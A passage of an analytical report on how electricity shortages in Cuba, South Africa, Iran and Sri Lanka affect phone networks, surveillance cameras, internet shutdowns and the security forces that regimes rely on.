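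In the Santiago case, however, the authorities sent police to a single protesting district and did not restore its power early. The neighbour who described the arrests said that power returned after two in the morning, as scheduled.

One night in one city can't show whether protests bring power back sooner, and accounts of lights coming on after a protest are hard to interpret. People tend to protest after 30 or 45 hours without power, when their turn for it may already be close. Many protests would therefore seem to succeed even if the grid operators hadn't heard of them. A fair test would compare the time of reconnection with the published timetable, and with reconnection times on similar circuits where nobody protested.

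That test has become harder to run. By August the cuts no longer followed a predictable schedule, and an outage could last 12 hours, 30 hours or longer. In July Havana's electricity company also switched from cutting power to large blocks of the city in turn to managing single circuits, which would make it easier to reward or punish one neighbourhood. The company said the old scheme no longer worked with so little power, which is plausible because July had the largest shortfalls on record.

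Bribery may explain why some streets and houses have power when the rest of their district is dark. The power company was investigating line workers in July for selling electricity in Havana, according to Diario de Cuba's *La Guiteras dura 26 minutos en línea* (2026).

### The claim that the blackouts are deliberate

Some opponents go further and say that the government causes the blackouts so that it can repress people without being seen. Alejandro González Acosta, a Cuba analyst at a Mexican university, proposed this as a theory on a CiberCuba talk show in July. *Blackouts in Cuba* (Vargas, 2026) reports that he sees the cuts as a way to break communications and isolate the population, so that there are no witnesses.

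Darkness and dead phones help the police in some ways. The photographs from Regla reached the newsroom a day late, and a neighbour watching from a balcony in Santiago said she heard more of the clash than she saw. But these effects would be the same if every blackout were an accident, so they don't show that any blackout was deliberate.

The evidence about causes fits a real shortage much better than deliberate blackouts. Foreign news agencies reported the missing tankers, and the utility publishes a daily list of broken units by name. Cutting the power to help the police would also have been an odd choice for the government, because lack of electricity was the main trigger for the protests of April and May. The state telephone company was meanwhile installing solar panels to keep people connected.

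Darkness also protects protesters. Cubans usually protest at night because they are harder to identify, and Sarmiento Pérez writes that the darkness gave people in Santiago the cover to blame the government aloud. For a ruler who wants to silence a district, ordering the phone company to block service there is easier than using a blackout.

A narrower version of the claim is harder to dismiss. With supply at less than half of demand, someone has to decide every evening which circuits stay dark, and an official could leave a troublesome district off for longer than necessary. Proof would require evidence of spare capacity that operators chose not to use, or switching records showing that power returned later to areas with protests than to comparable quiet areas. Vargas's account of González Acosta's theory includes neither.

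### Telling a power failure from an ordered shutdown

When phones stop working during a protest, residents often suspect that the government ordered it. Cuba's government has given such orders before, as Iran's has. During the July 2021 protests, NetBlocks confirmed that Cuban networks were blocking WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Telegram. A power cut can't block individual apps, because a mast without electricity loses every service at once.

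Several clues help to separate the two causes:

| Clue | Power failure | Ordered shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Where service stops | Places without electricity | Also places where the lights are on |
| How it stops | Mast by mast, as batteries run down | Many masts within minutes |
| What stops | Everything on the dead mast | Often mobile data or certain apps, while calls still work |
| When it returns | After the mains or a generator comes back | At a time unrelated to the power supply |

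Cuba's worn-out equipment makes these clues harder to read. Where a mast's batteries are dead, it stops working as soon as the street loses power, with no gradual decline. Where generators run on Etecsa's timetable, a whole town can lose service at exactly ten in the morning, which looks like an ordered shutdown but is caused by a lack of diesel. People can also lose their signal while their own lights are on, if the mast or exchange serving them is on a different circuit.

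It is unclear whether the mobile data outages reported in Centro Habana and Regla in June were deliberate. Residents said that service began to fail just as the first gatherings were announced, according to CiberCuba's *Cubans report internet outages amid a growing wave of protests*. Etecsa gave no explanation. The neighbourhoods had been without power for more than 30 hours, long after most backup batteries would have run down. Any mast still working must have had another source of power, so a sudden loss at the start of a protest looks suspicious. But hundreds of people trying to upload video through the one or two working masts could also have overloaded them. Users' complaints are not enough to decide between these explanations, though measurements from each mast could do so if compared with the times when each circuit lost power.

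### The missing evidence on cameras

There seems to be no published account of whether Cuba's street cameras keep working during a blackout. The nearest evidence is in *Los locos del apagón* (Sánchez, 2026), which describes Havana in early July with its traffic lights out. A camera at the same crossing would probably have lost mains power too. It might have had a battery, and some cameras must be on the protected circuits that never lose power, but nobody outside the government appears to know how many.

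The police who filmed protesters in La Lisa did not need to identify them on the spot, because State Security habitually records crowds this way to identify people later. An officer's phone or hand-held camera runs for hours on one charge, and a patrol car can recharge it. The officer can also walk up to the people the police want to identify, whereas a fixed camera covers only its own corner.

Police could also automate part of the identification by running such footage through a face-matching program days after the protest, in a single building with a generator. These reports contain no evidence that Cuba does this. The method would work even if the street and the phone mast had no power, but it would still require an officer's involvement.

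### Informants in the same dark street

Cuba's oldest surveillance network uses no electricity. The government founded the Committees for the Defence of the Revolution in 1960 to have supporters on each block watch for opponents. A neighbour can recognise a voice in the dark and pass on a name in conversation. The Santiago resident who described the 18 arrests said the police had infiltrated the neighbourhood. She may have been guessing, but infiltration would explain how officers chose whom to arrest a few hours after a protest that nobody could see clearly.

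The patrols lasted because they needed little fuel and faced mostly small crowds, such as the thirty people in Regla. Officers could disperse a crowd on one street and drive to the next. The failing phone network may also have helped them, as similar failures may have helped Venezuela's government in 2019. The reports from May to September describe no unit that refused orders.

All this supports the fourth premise of the power constraint, that human forces last longer than machines when supplies fail. It also shows a risk for rulers who rely on such forces, since informants live through the blackout with everyone else and may join the protests. The president of the block's committee was among the people blocking the street in Luyanó, carrying a Cuban flag. An activist recalled him saying that he was a revolutionary but had had enough of the lack of power and water. Using cameras instead of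 informants would avoid this risk, but a camera probably would not have recorded the protest after 45 hours without electricity.

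## South Africa: what scheduled power cuts do to phone masts, cameras and crime

The Cuban figures show how many phone masts can stop working in a long shortage, but South Africa has better records of how many hours each mast lasts and what it costs to keep it on. Eskom, the state power company, cut electricity according to a published timetable, and phone companies later told the communications regulator, ICASA, how their equipment had coped. Eskom was insolvent and depended on government bailouts, but South Africa is a democracy whose government remained solvent and kept paying its police. Its records are therefore good evidence of how long the equipment runs, though they reveal little about what a bankrupt ruler would protect.

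### Eight stages of load shedding

Eskom began load shedding in 2007 and now has eight stages, each cutting demand by up to another 1,000 MW. At stage 1, a neighbourhood loses power up to three times in four days, for about two hours each time. At stage 6, the highest Eskom has used, the cuts can total six hours a day, according to *Crime in the Dark* (Imelda and Guo, 2024). The timetable lists the hours each neighbourhood would lose power at each stage, but Eskom often announces the stage at short notice.

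The worst year was 2023. The state broadcaster SABC counted cuts on 335 days and for almost 7,000 hours, including 1,060 hours at stage 6, according to ICASA's *Findings Document on the Inquiry into the Effects of Loadshedding*. Eskom was cutting power somewhere in the country during those hours, but no single neighbourhood lost power for that long.

Eskom brought back load shedding on 31 January 2025 after unexpected breakdowns and then suspended it again, according to Briefly's *SAPS Hard Hit by Load Reduction*. By early 2026 national load shedding had largely stopped, but Eskom still practised "load reduction", cutting off areas where it says illegal connections overload the local equipment.

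### How long the masts lasted

MTN, the second-largest mobile operator, told TechCentral that its base station batteries last about six to 12 hours and take 12 to 18 hours to recharge. When cuts come close together, the batteries may not have time to recharge fully. One internet provider described to ICASA a night with cuts from 10 p.m. to 2.30 a.m. and from 4 to 6.30 a.m. A full six-hour battery would have an hour and a half left after the first cut. If it recharges steadily over 12 hours, the 90 minutes of mains power between the cuts would add 45 minutes. The mast would go off at 6.15 a.m., 15 minutes before the power returned.

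The same battery would do worse over a longer period of heavy cuts. Reuters reported in April 2023, in an article carried by TechCentral, that the cuts lasted up to ten hours a day. At ten hours a day, the other 14 hours would restore only seven hours of running time, so the mast would be off for about three hours every day.

By this arithmetic, a battery in good condition should survive six hours of cuts a day if the cuts are well spread out, but many masts failed sooner. The operator Rain told ICASA that its network availability was 98.6 per cent or lower at stage 1 and fell below 93 per cent at stage 2, because some batteries could not last through a full cut. Telkom's batteries lasted about two hours. It needed diesel generators from stage 4 and could not keep parts of its network on at stage 6. Vodacom, the largest operator, coped up to stage 4. MTN also found its batteries much less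 effective beyond stage 4, and in Johannesburg the usual cuts of two and a half hours grew to up to five, as TechCentral reported.

One reason is that the operators had bought these batteries for occasional failures. *The Impact of Power Outages on Network Performance and Availability* (Nkopodi, 2026) notes that the networks were not designed for long outages. Batteries also wore out early, as in Cuba. Edelnet, a small internet provider, told ICASA that its batteries now lasted only two to three years.

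The networks still did much better than the grid. Vodacom kept availability above 88 per cent when the grid was supplying only 67 per cent. Zambia had a worse shortage in 2024, with about three hours of grid power a day and batteries that ran down in four to six hours. Availability of its 4G network fell from 95.8 per cent in January to 80.5 per cent in October, according to a presentation published by ITU (2026), the United Nations telecommunications agency. Grid power and batteries alone would have left the masts off for most of the day, so generators or other sources must have kept many of them running.

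Nkopodi explains that when a mast shuts down, nearby phones try to connect to neighbouring masts, which can become overloaded. Police could still locate a phone that reached a more distant mast, though less precisely. At 88 per cent availability, a phone-tracking system would therefore still work, but with gaps, mostly in districts where the power had been off for hours.

### What backup power cost

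Vodacom spent about 4 billion rand on energy supply and security in the three years before April 2023. That is roughly 267,000 rand for each of its 15,000 towers, or $15,000 at 18 rand to the dollar. Fuel, repairs, security and other running costs added about 300 million rand a year, or $1,100 per tower.

South Africa's telecoms companies spent 2.5 billion rand on batteries and 930 million on generators in 2023 (Mzekandaba, 2024, *ICASA counts load-shedding costs for telcos*). The total was about $190 million, in a country of some 62 million people. The same spending per head would cost the imagined country of ten million about $30 million, enough to pay its 40,000 police and soldiers $250 a month for three months. A government that had stopped paying its police might well find that much money, but it would need it in foreign currency and before the blackouts began.

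In April 2023, MTN had 12,900 towers but only about 3,000 diesel generators. Operators concentrated their extra equipment on high-revenue sites, mainly in big cities. A ruler worried about crowds would probably protect many of the same sites.

Generators need little fuel if batteries supply most of the backup power. At stages 5 and 6, MTN used 450,000 litres a month in more than 2,000 generators, according to Mining Weekly's *Telcos feeling pressure of sustained levels of loadshedding*. That is at most 7.5 litres a day for each generator, about a tenth of what Hatt and Kolta found for a tower that runs on diesel around the clock. Scheduled cuts therefore require much less fuel than a grid collapse, as long as the batteries work.

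### Thieves followed the batteries

Vodacom's towers were attacked 600 to 700 times a month in early 2023, a yearly rate of one attack for every two towers. The company was losing about 5,500 batteries a year. At a site in Soweto, outside Johannesburg, thieves broke through concrete to take cables, radio equipment and an air conditioner.

The cuts made theft easier by darkening the sites, and the backup equipment that operators installed gave thieves more to steal. Rain told ICASA that vandals attacked base stations after it had installed batteries there, cancelling out the batteries' benefit at those sites. Tower companies recorded a 250 per cent increase in generator losses during stage 6 in 2022. MTN described a shift from petty thieves to organised gangs, some of whose members posed as contractors so that local people would not challenge them.

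Telkom's vandalised sites had no backup power left, so the company replaced their batteries as part of a programme to strengthen the network. A ruler could pay guards to protect the masts. With one guard per mast on each of three shifts, the imagined country's 3,000 base stations would need 9,000 guards, nearly a quarter of the human force that the machines were supposed to replace. Concrete bunkers and patrols would reduce that number, but some guards would still be needed.

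### Police stations on generators

Most South African police stations had emergency generators for power cuts. In the 2022–23 financial year, police minister Bheki Cele told parliament that 72 of the more than 1,100 stations had none, according to IOL. Nineteen of the 72 were in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria. Cele promised generators for 31 stations by the end of that financial year and for the other 41 in the next.

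The police gave parliament a different count in February 2023, saying that 26 of 289 stations lacked generators, 20 of them in the Eastern Cape, where Cele had counted 11. Daily Maverick's *Power crisis is empowering criminals* (2023) does not explain how the police chose the 289 stations. It reports that generators were breaking down more often from overuse and that the police wanted battery inverters as a second backup.

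A generator at the police station solved only part of the problem. Calls to stations failed because the phone network was down, and officers fell behind in registering cases and assigning them to detectives. Staff at stations without power wrote information in registers and entered it into the computer later. A police union spokesman said some stations in the Eastern Cape closed at about 6 p.m. because they had no electricity. Human police could keep working with paper and torches, though evidently they did so badly.

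Lieutenant-General Maropeng Mamotheti also told a Human Rights Commission inquiry into load reduction that the police had to divert fuel from patrol cars to station generators. South Africa was not short of imported fuel, so the constraint was the police budget. In a country with a fuel shortage, diverting fuel this way would weaken a human force as well, which counts somewhat against the premise that people outlast machines.

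In May 2023 a court ordered the government to take reasonable steps within 60 days to give police stations, schools and public health facilities uninterrupted power. President Cyril Ramaphosa warned that complying would collapse the grid, according to Daily News (2023). Thousands of schools share lines with ordinary homes, so sparing every school would also spare those homes and leave much less demand to cut. Sparing a few sites is easier. Western Cape Government Health's *Impact of Load Shedding on WCG Health* describes municipalities that could keep a hospital connected while switching off every other customer on the same network. A government could spare a police headquarters in the same way.

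### Cameras that failed for other reasons

In Durban, only 98 of the city's 499 cameras worked in February 2023, a month with stage 6 cuts. The city's head of disaster management blamed problems with a fibre-optic cable contract that had delayed repairs. Sewshanker, an opposition councillor, called this an unacceptable excuse in *Only 98 of 499 cctv cameras are working in eThekwini Municipality* (2023), but did not blame the power cuts either.

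MyBroadband's *People are breaking public CCTV cameras in South Africa* (2026) reports that 269 of the 960 cameras in Gauteng's provincial network, or 28 per cent, were offline at the start of April 2026. Vandals had damaged 36 of the 89 affected sites. The other 53 had failed because of their backup equipment, which had either water-damaged batteries or faulty inverters, the devices that convert battery power for the equipment. National load shedding had largely stopped by then. In response to criticism, the Gauteng Provincial Government said that the overwhelming majority of its cameras still worked and that it was improving the batteries.

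Keeping the network running costs 12 to 15 million rand a year, or at least 12,500 rand per camera. One of the AI cameras in the earlier estimate uses about 145 kWh a year, which would cost about 435 rand at 3 rand per kWh. Upkeep therefore costs roughly 30 times as much as the camera's electricity. This fits Beirut, where cameras failed, probably in part because repairs were unaffordable. Neither Durban nor Gauteng appears to have published how many hours a camera can run on its battery.

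### Crime on either side of Cape Town's supply boundary

Cape Town's municipal company supplies electricity to part of the city and Eskom supplies the rest. The municipality owns Steenbras, a pumped-storage plant that can generate 180 MW by releasing water stored uphill. With this power, the municipality can often impose a lower stage of cuts than Eskom does in the rest of the city. Imelda and Guo used this difference to estimate how outages affect crime.

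The researchers compared monthly crime counts at 48 police stations in the municipal area and 14 in Eskom's area from 2016 to 2023. Crime in the two areas followed similar trends in 2016 and 2017, and there was no load shedding from the start of 2016 until June 2018. The researchers measured how far crime in Eskom's area diverged from crime in the municipal area after that, adjusting for lasting differences between stations, citywide changes, weather and neighbourhood characteristics.

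The first two columns of figures in the table show the change in Eskom's area since 2017 relative to the municipal area. The last column shows the estimated effect of ten more hours of night-time cuts in a month. All figures are approximate percentages.

| Type of crime | 2021 | 2023 | Ten more night hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | +15% | +14% | +2.6% |
| Robbery | +22% | +21% | +4.0% |
| Violent crime | +16% | +16% | +3.2% |
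| Theft | +16% | +22% | +3.1% |
| Burglary | +1% | +10% | −0.2% |

At an average police station, ten more hours of night-time power cuts meant about eight more crimes a month, on top of a normal 295. Daytime cuts had no clear effect. Crime rose more in areas with fewer street lights and more informal housing. None of the burglary figures is statistically significant. Imelda and Guo suggest that people stay home to guard their property when they expect a cut, which may explain this.

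The size of the gap in outages is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper gives a gap of 2.3 hours a day in 2022 and 5 hours a day in 2023, which would be about 1,800 hours in 2023 alone. But its summary table shows an average gap of 14 hours a month across all eight years, or about 1,340 hours in total.

A more serious problem is that crime did not follow the outages closely. The gap in crime between the two areas was as large in 2021 as in 2023, although the gap in outage hours was widest in 2023. Something else may have pushed crime up in Eskom's area from 2020. The pandemic, for example, may have hit its poorer neighbourhoods harder. Imelda and Guo reply that both areas share one labour market and that formal employment followed similar trends in each, but that comparison does not cover informal work.

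The police data are monthly, so they cannot show whether a robbery happened during a cut. The night-time result means only that total crime was higher in months with more night-time cuts. According to Western Cape Government Health, Steenbras lowers the stage only between 5 a.m. and 10 p.m., while the study counts 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. as night. Most of the extra night-time cuts in Eskom's area must therefore have come in the evening, when it is still light for part of the year.

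As a check, Imelda and Guo looked at commercial crime, drug offences, driving offences and illegal firearms, which outages should affect less, and found no consistent increase. For most of these crimes, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 14 per cent rise. Police also discover many drug and driving offences through their own patrols, so fewer patrols during blackouts could hide an increase. In another analysis, based on how much of each police station's area Eskom supplies, the effect on theft disappears and burglary rises. The results for robbery and violent crime are more robust.

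Lal, Lee and Query found no effect on crime from the Texas blackouts of 2021, which were short and had no timetable that criminals could use. In *The Inequitable Impact of Equal Rationing*, Mosillo (2025) found that South Africa's poorest areas lost 28 per cent more of their night-time light during cuts than the richest, despite equal exposure, though the study did not cover crime. The same cut therefore leaves a poor district darker, and the part of Cape Town that Eskom supplies is poorer than the rest. Some of the crime that Imelda and Guo attribute to longer cuts may come from poorer areas having less backup power.

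The study probably shows that long evening cuts make street crime somewhat easier. It cannot separate the effect of losing cameras from that of losing street lights, alarms and phone calls to the police, so it doesn't measure how much a camera network contributes to control of the streets.

### What stops first, and what kept it running

Street cameras without a working battery stopped as soon as the power was cut. Telkom's battery-backed sites lasted about two hours, and MTN's masts lasted six to 12 hours if their batteries were full. Sites with generators kept working until the diesel ran out or the generator broke down. Sentech, the state company that transmits radio and television, had 139 generators and reported five to 15 failures a month from heavy use.

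Large single sites coped best with power cuts. When a substation fire cut power to the SABC's headquarters in Johannesburg, the broadcaster ran the site on generators for eight days without a blackout. A police data centre could presumably do the same.

The scattered masts and cameras stayed on only because solvent companies kept buying batteries and fuel. A ruler who still had money could buy batteries for all of them, but would have to replace those batteries within two or three years if they wore out as fast as Edelnet's.

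## Iran: cameras, phones and internet shutdowns in a country short of power

Iran already uses cameras, a reporting app and phone records for much of its enforcement of the hijab law, which requires women to cover their hair in public. The country has also had severe power cuts every year since 2024. When millions protested in January 2026, the government shut down most of the country's communications, including some that its own officials used, and sent armed men into the streets.

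### From a number plate to an impounded car

The best-documented tool is Nazer, a phone app for reporting women who travel by car with their hair uncovered. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran obtained a copy and describes it in *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). Only police officers and state-vetted volunteers can use it. They enter the place, time and number plate. The app then flags the car to the police and texts a warning to its registered owner. If the owner ignores the warning, the police can impound the car. An update in September 2024 added taxis, ambulances and public transport.

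Fixed cameras can also lead police to seize a car. One woman whose car they took near an airport in early 2024 said a camera had caught her number plate and alerted them. Officers still had to stop the cars and take them to car parks. Owners waited for hours at police stations to get them back, sometimes with hundreds of other women. In June 2024 the police announced they had released 8,000 cars seized over the hijab rules.

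There is less evidence that the more advanced tools work. In May 2024 a state-affiliated news agency published video of drones monitoring women's dress on Kish Island, and press reports described another drone at the Tehran book fair. The video confirms that the drones flew, but not that police used them to identify or punish anyone.

An official announced face recognition for hijab enforcement shortly before the protests of September 2022, according to Scientific American's *How Iran Is Using the Protests to Block More Open Internet Access*. More than two years later, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) still said only that a Tehran university had "reportedly" installed such software at its entrance. Guards there reportedly turned away about 200 women without a chador, a full-length cloak, along with men in T-shirts,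 though they could have spotted these violations without the software.

In April 2025 the head of Tehran's traffic control company promised 15,000 more cameras by March 2026, according to the UN report *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). It is unclear how many the city has installed. In October 2025 another Tehran official announced a plan to have 80,000 trained volunteers enforce the hijab rules, so officials evidently did not expect machines to enforce the rules alone.

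### Fifteen minutes in Isfahan

The police in Isfahan combine several of these tools to identify women on foot. Filterwatch's *A Battlefield Named Isfahan* (2025), by a group that monitors internet controls in Iran, draws on interviews with nearly twenty people, some of whom worked for organisations involved. Police operators watch the street cameras, and when they see a woman without a headscarf, they text her location to agents nearby.

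An agent then has two ways to find out who she is. A device that imitates a phone mast can record her SIM card's identity number from up to 500 metres away. A card reader can get her national identity number from a card in her bag, but only from less than a metre away. Her name and telephone number come from phone companies' records or government databases, and she receives a warning by text.

One woman received a warning less than 15 minutes after she walked through the main square. The system also makes mistakes. One man received a warning about his sister's clothes because she was carrying his identity card. The head of the local agency that sends the messages confirmed 97,500 warnings but denied that the agency used the city's cameras.

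A power cut would affect these steps differently. The portable devices run on batteries, and the imitation mast might even catch more phones than usual, because a phone that has lost its usual mast looks for another signal. But the agent would have only a number until the phone company's records were available, and the warning could not arrive until a real mast was working again.

### A shortage of 25,000 megawatts

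Iran has some of the world's largest reserves of oil and gas, so its shortage has different causes from Lebanon's or Cuba's. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, says demand for electricity has grown twice as fast as generation since 2018, and also blames old equipment, subsidised prices and drought. Low prices and missed investment caused a similar slow decline in Venezuela, though the Iranian state was still paying for a large security apparatus.

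Ali Nikbakht, the chairman of Iran's power plant association, put the shortage at 20,000 MW for the year to March 2025. He forecast 25,000 MW for the following year, about a third of consumption, according to Iran International's *Iran unable to meet one-third of its power demand, warns industry chief*, from a broadcaster critical of the government. Nikbakht was arguing for more investment in power plants, so he had a reason to choose high figures. The closures suggest that the shortage was severe all the same:

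- **Winter 2024–25.** Government offices, banks and schools closed, and unplanned blackouts disrupted life across more than half of the country, as Sharifi reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.
- **Summer 2025.** The government declared 23 July a holiday to save power and water. In August public offices closed or worked shorter hours in at least 15 of the 31 provinces, while emergency and frontline services stayed open, according to GPS Daily's *Iran orders office closures as heatwave strains power grid*, an AFP report. Rolling blackouts also hit factories.
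- **Summer 2026.** American strikes on electrical facilities in the south cut the grid's capacity by 4,200 MW, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Iranians suffer from power blackouts during war and heatwave*. One of them hit a power plant on Kish, the island where the drones had watched women two years earlier. The shortage continued even though war damage had already shut down the largest industrial users.

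Phone masts in Iran failed when their backup batteries ran out during power cuts, as in Cuba and South Africa. Iran International reported in May 2025 that operators were shutting down masts for this reason. That August Alireza Rafiei, the head of the mobile operator Irancell, warned customers to expect three hours without internet every day. He said the power cuts were so frequent that the batteries often could not recharge between them, Iran International reported.

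Reports of the outages also describe police officers directing traffic by hand where traffic lights had failed, but they do not mention police cameras or databases. It is unclear whether those systems failed too, or for how long.

The police continued enforcement through the shortage, at least between power cuts. They were still seizing cars in late January 2025, after a winter of closures. In May 2025, when phone masts were already losing power, they sent one woman a fifth warning and gave her 48 hours to have her own car impounded. Daily cuts of a few hours can delay a text message or a seizure, but the police can still find a car's owner at the same address that evening.

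Iran's total electricity supply was also more than enough to run the imagined machine-based force. Scaled up to the country's 92 million people, the force would need about 260 MW. If a 25,000 MW shortage is a third of demand, about 50,000 MW remains, and the force would use about 0.5 per cent of that. In July 2026 the government ordered ministries and public institutions in Tehran to cut electricity use by at least 30 per cent during working hours and 70 per cent after closing, according to CTech. It is unclear whether the police had to comply.

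### Bitcoin farms and priority supply

A Bitcoin farm is a reasonable stand-in for a police data centre. It runs many computers day and night to earn digital currency, and nearby households get no benefit from the electricity it uses. If powerful institutions kept such farms running while homes were dark, a government could presumably do the same for its surveillance computers.

Iran's government licensed more than 10,000 cryptocurrency mining facilities in 2022, according to the Middle East Forum's *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*. Iran International reported that a mine built with Chinese investors in a special economic zone in Rafsanjan paid the cheap electricity rates offered to miners. According to the Middle East Institute, mining can take hundreds of megawatts from the grid, and foreign companies have the government's tacit or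 even full approval.

It is much less certain that mining farms with military connections kept running through the cuts. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, alleges that state-backed miners take free electricity under armed protection, but it cites only "multiple sources". The Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to Iran's government, argues that mining has strengthened the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the political system. Both may be right, but proof would require something like meter readings from a named farm while the surrounding district had no power, and nobody appears to have published any.

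ChainCatcher also reports that parliament passed a law in 2022 letting the military build its own power plants and transmission lines. If this is true, it matters more for surveillance than the Bitcoin does, because a barracks or data centre with its own plant does not need the grid operator to exempt it from power cuts.

Illegal cryptocurrency mining provides better evidence about priority supply, even though the miners had no official priority. By July 2025 the authorities had seized more than 250,000 unlicensed devices, many hidden in abandoned houses and on farms, according to Iran International. Each uses 2 to 3.5 kW, so running them all at once would have drawn 500 to 875 MW, two to three times what the imagined machine-based force needs. That probably never happened. One Iranian cryptocurrency expert put the country's share of the worldwide Bitcoin network at under 0.1 per cent in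 December 2024, which would take only tens of megawatts. But if miners could run even half of these devices in secret on a failing grid, the police could surely have powered the machine-based force.

Mining does not explain the shortage, since even 875 MW of mining is only 3.5 per cent of a 25,000 MW shortfall. Fortune (2021) reported that in May 2021 officials partly blamed miners for that year's blackouts, and that the government banned mining and sent spies to find computers hidden in homes and mosques. The shortages became much larger after that year.

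### What the government switched off in January 2026

The protests began on 28 December 2025 over the economic crisis and spread to all 31 provinces. For the first eleven days the authorities disrupted the internet only in selected places, such as the area around Tehran's Grand Bazaar. Phones there often showed a connection, but apps would not load.

On 8 January the Supreme National Security Council ordered a nationwide shutdown, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), and the state company that carries most of Iran's international traffic carried it out. Ordinary traffic began to fall at about 8 p.m. Tehran time and had almost stopped by 10.15 p.m. The authorities also cut the National Information Network, a domestic internet that the state had spent more than a decade building to keep local services running during such shutdowns. Text messages,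 mobile calls and landlines failed. Even privileged SIM cards, which normally give officials and loyalists an unfiltered connection, stopped working at first.

The shutdown was clearly ordered, not caused by a power failure. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that about 98 per cent of Iran's IPv4 addresses, the older and more widely used type, remained listed in the worldwide routing system. Iranian equipment was therefore still sending other networks routes to those addresses while filters at the border discarded the traffic. Ten days later Google Search came back while YouTube stayed blocked, another sign of deliberate filtering.

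Earlier shutdowns had been narrower. The table combines the accounts by Filterwatch and by Aceto and colleagues.

| Shutdown | Duration | What the authorities cut | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 6 to 7 days | Most international traffic | The domestic network |
| September 2022 | About 100 hours, at night, over two weeks | Mobile internet | Fixed lines |
| June 2025, war with Israel | About two weeks, including 2.5 days of near-total cut-off | Most international traffic | The domestic network |
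| January 2026 | Near-total for about ten days, then partial | International and domestic internet, texts and calls | A small remnant |

In January 2026 the government also shut down communications that its own enforcement depended on. The Nazer app runs over the domestic network, and its warnings go out as text messages, which did not return until 15 or 16 January. Unless the police had a separate connection, they could not have used Nazer during the deadliest days of the protests. Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026) reports that people also lost access to banking and government services. But parts of the domestic network must have worked some of the time, because Filterwatch also reports that hundreds of thousands of people exchanged messages through an app that relied on it.

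The shutdown cost the economy an estimated 5 trillion tomans a day, and the government began to restore selected services after nine days. By 12 February traffic was still only 59 per cent of its earlier level. A grid collapse also makes it harder for a government's opponents to communicate, without any order to cut them off, as may have happened in Venezuela. But a government can end a deliberate shutdown when it chooses, and can keep some lines open.

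### Who stayed online

*Who Had Access to the Internet During the Shutdown?* (2026), by ASL19, a group that promotes internet access for Iranians, shows which connections stayed open. It examined 48 large news channels on Telegram, a messaging service that people in Iran can reach only through an international connection. During the shutdown, the channels' combined output fell from about 5,600 posts a day to about 600.

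Only 14 of the 48 channels kept posting through the first three days. They included the state broadcaster and several channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards or other armed forces, one of which posted more than before. The government's news agency, IRNA, posted nothing on its channel until 21 January. The channel linked to the office of Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, resumed posting on 13 January, the day he condemned the protests.

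So the priority list was short, and it favoured the security forces over the civilian government. Keeping a few dozen connections open takes very little power. If police and military units had closed networks, those networks would not appear in these posts.

The government still needed people to carry out the internet shutdown. In January Rafiei, who had warned about Irancell's flat batteries the previous summer, lost his job. Industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had disagreed with the authorities about the shutdown's technical methods. His successor has close ties to the defence ministry. Iran's rulers have good reason to care who runs such systems, because strikes by oil and power workers helped to bring down the shah in 1978 and 1979.

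### Men with rifles

The killing increased sharply soon after the phones went dead. On 9 January Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". In its preliminary 2026 findings, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reports that witnesses in Tehran and nearby Karaj and Fardis saw security forces fire into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. Some rode motorcycles to chase protesters. The forces included police special forces, plainclothes agents, Revolutionary Guards and members of the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guards.

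A state foundation counted 3,117 dead. A human rights group that the mission considers credible put the figure at more than 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces. The commander of the police special forces denied that the police had used firearms against protesters. Accounts from doctors and witnesses, and photographs of gunshot wounds, indicate that the security forces used more than water cannon and paintballs, but they do not always show which force fired.

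This account of the killing includes no armed drones or robots. Machines played a part through the internet shutdown, which helped hide the killing by keeping people in one city from learning what was happening in the next. The shooting required thousands of men to obey during an economic crisis that was presumably reducing the value of their pay too. According to the payroll argument, such men will eventually refuse. In January enough of them still obeyed, using weapons that would have worked just as well in a power cut.

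Machines may have played a larger part in the arrests. The Guards' intelligence organisation said security and intelligence forces had summoned at least 11,000 people by 26 January, and a human rights group estimated more than 50,000 arrests by the end of February. The mission does not explain how officers identified most of these people. Some arrests needed no technology because wounded protesters went to hospitals, and at one hospital a witness saw many of them with their hands tied to their beds.

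The police could have used camera footage or phone records to identify protesters who got home unhurt. Blocking calls and internet access does not by itself stop a phone from registering with the nearest mast. If the masts and the core network still had power, operators could have logged which phones were near each protest. A power failure would have prevented this once the backup batteries ran out. There is no public evidence that Iran's operators kept such logs in January.

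## Sri Lanka, Syria and Madagascar: governments that fell during power shortages

The governments of Venezuela, Cuba and Iran survived their power shortages, but those of Sri Lanka, Syria and Madagascar fell. In the last three countries, the public lost electricity weeks or years before the security forces stopped protecting the ruler. Whether machines could have saved these rulers depends on why the forces stopped. Machines would probably have failed too if the forces lacked the fuel to move, but they might have saved the ruler if the forces had fuel and refused to fight.

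### Sri Lanka: from two hours without power to thirteen

In Sri Lanka, a shortage of dollars quickly led to power cuts. On 21 and 22 February 2022 the cuts lasted two hours. The next day they lasted four and a half, rotating between regions from 8.30 a.m. to 10.30 p.m., because fuel shortages had reduced the grid's supply by about 700 MW, according to the Taipei Times (2022). By the end of March the power was off for 13 hours a day, and hospitals that had run out of medicines were suspending routine surgery, AFP's *Sri Lanka crisis forces 13-hour blackouts, hospitals stop surgery* (2022) reported.

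Sri Lanka's government stopped paying its foreign debts only on 12 April, after the long blackouts had begun. In Lebanon, the fuel subsidy ended about 17 months after the default. This is good evidence for the first premise of the power constraint, that fiscal crises cut a country's electricity and fuel, and can do so in time to matter.

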